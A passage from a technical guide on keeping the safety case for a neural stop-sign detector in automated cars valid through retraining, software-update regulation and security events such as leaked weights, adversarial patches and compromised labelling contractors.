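| New camera | All image-based tests with new recordings, because the old images no longer match the input |
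| New tracker or brakes | Derivation of the target, and vehicle tests in which testers suppress detections |
| Wider ODD | Tests in the added conditions, and a new calculation of how often each condition occurs |

With a new tracker, the measured recall of the component remains valid, but the target may not.

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation. One subclause covers retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment together, so a supplier that follows the document can hardly treat retraining as routine maintenance. Another covers "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". The argument therefore needs periodic review even if the network has not changed, because new roadworks signs or different traffic can make old test data unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues' assurance framework also feeds monitoring results back into the test scenarios and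 their pass/fail criteria.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified management system for software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the change affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software in the car to the approval. The regulation doesn't set a minimum detection recall for conditions such as night, so the supplier has to include the test for each condition in its own update procedure.

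Regulators are still working out how these rules should apply. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers apply for new approvals that distinguish between software for cars already on the road and software for new cars. For automated driving, "system updates and thresholds" is listed for the drafting group's second phase, and the group's proposals are due by January 2029.

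In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested regulating AI through an audited management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would cover data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring, and model updates would not need re-approval. That would save authorities a lot of work if suppliers retrain their networks often. However, the supplier in the example could have followed a careful procedure and still released a network that is worse at night. The proposal would be safer if it required a pass limit for every condition and if auditors checked the results as well as the procedure.

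### Security events that reopen the argument

An argument can also lose its support without any change to the car. Before release, the team should list in the safety case the events that could cause this, and state who decides whether the cars may keep driving if one occurs.

| Event | Claim in doubt | First thing to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights leak | The component withstands the named attacker | How the file got out, and whether the intruder could also change it |
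| Researchers publish a new patch attack | The component withstands the named attacker | Whether the new patch hides more signs than the strongest one tested |
| An intruder gains access to the labelling contractor | The evidence is trustworthy | Which training and test images the contractor handled |
| Someone steals the key that signs updates | The cars run the network that passed the test | Whether the checksums in the fleet match the test report |
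| Attackers take over a fleet operator's computers | The cars run the tested version with the tested settings | Which commands and settings the cars accept from the operator |

Regulation No. 155 leaves a gap around fleet operators, because they are the manufacturer's customers, not its suppliers. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of April 2026 warns that a car could receive unauthorised requests from an operator under attack, and proposes that manufacturers tell operators what security controls their workstations need.

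If the weights of the stop-sign network appear on a public website, recall on ordinary signs doesn't change, because the cars still run the same network. The effect on the patch claim depends on how the team tested it. If the designers of the test patches had access only to similar public networks, the claim doesn't cover the more capable attackers who can now use the leaked weights. With the invented figures used earlier, recall on patched signs could fall from 85% to 20%.

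If the designers had full knowledge of the network, as in the seven-claim argument, the claim is still true, but it covers only the best patch that two experts could produce in a month. Any number of people can now work on the file for as long as they like. The team also has to raise the patch's feasibility in the threat analysis from medium to high.

The leak may have undermined other claims. An intruder who copied the file from the build server may also have been able to replace it before the supplier signed it, so the supplier needs to compare the signed file with a trusted copy stored elsewhere. If the intruder also had access to the training images, the network may contain a backdoor. The supplier would then have to trace the images to their source and perhaps retrain from a clean copy.

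Until the supplier has new test results, the manufacturer could keep the cars away from roadworks, where signs may be missing from the map. A patch designed for the leaked network may also work on a new one trained on nearly the same images, so the supplier has to test the old patches on the retrained network, in addition to the tests that any retraining requires.

Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to monitor attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year, or more often if relevant. A leak should be reported before the annual report is due.

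It is less clear who does this work when the manufacturer no longer exists. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN working party in May 2026 about the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and about vehicle safety if a manufacturer shuts down. If the maker of the stop-sign car closed after six years, many of its cars could still be on the road, and it is unclear who would test them against a patch published in year seven.
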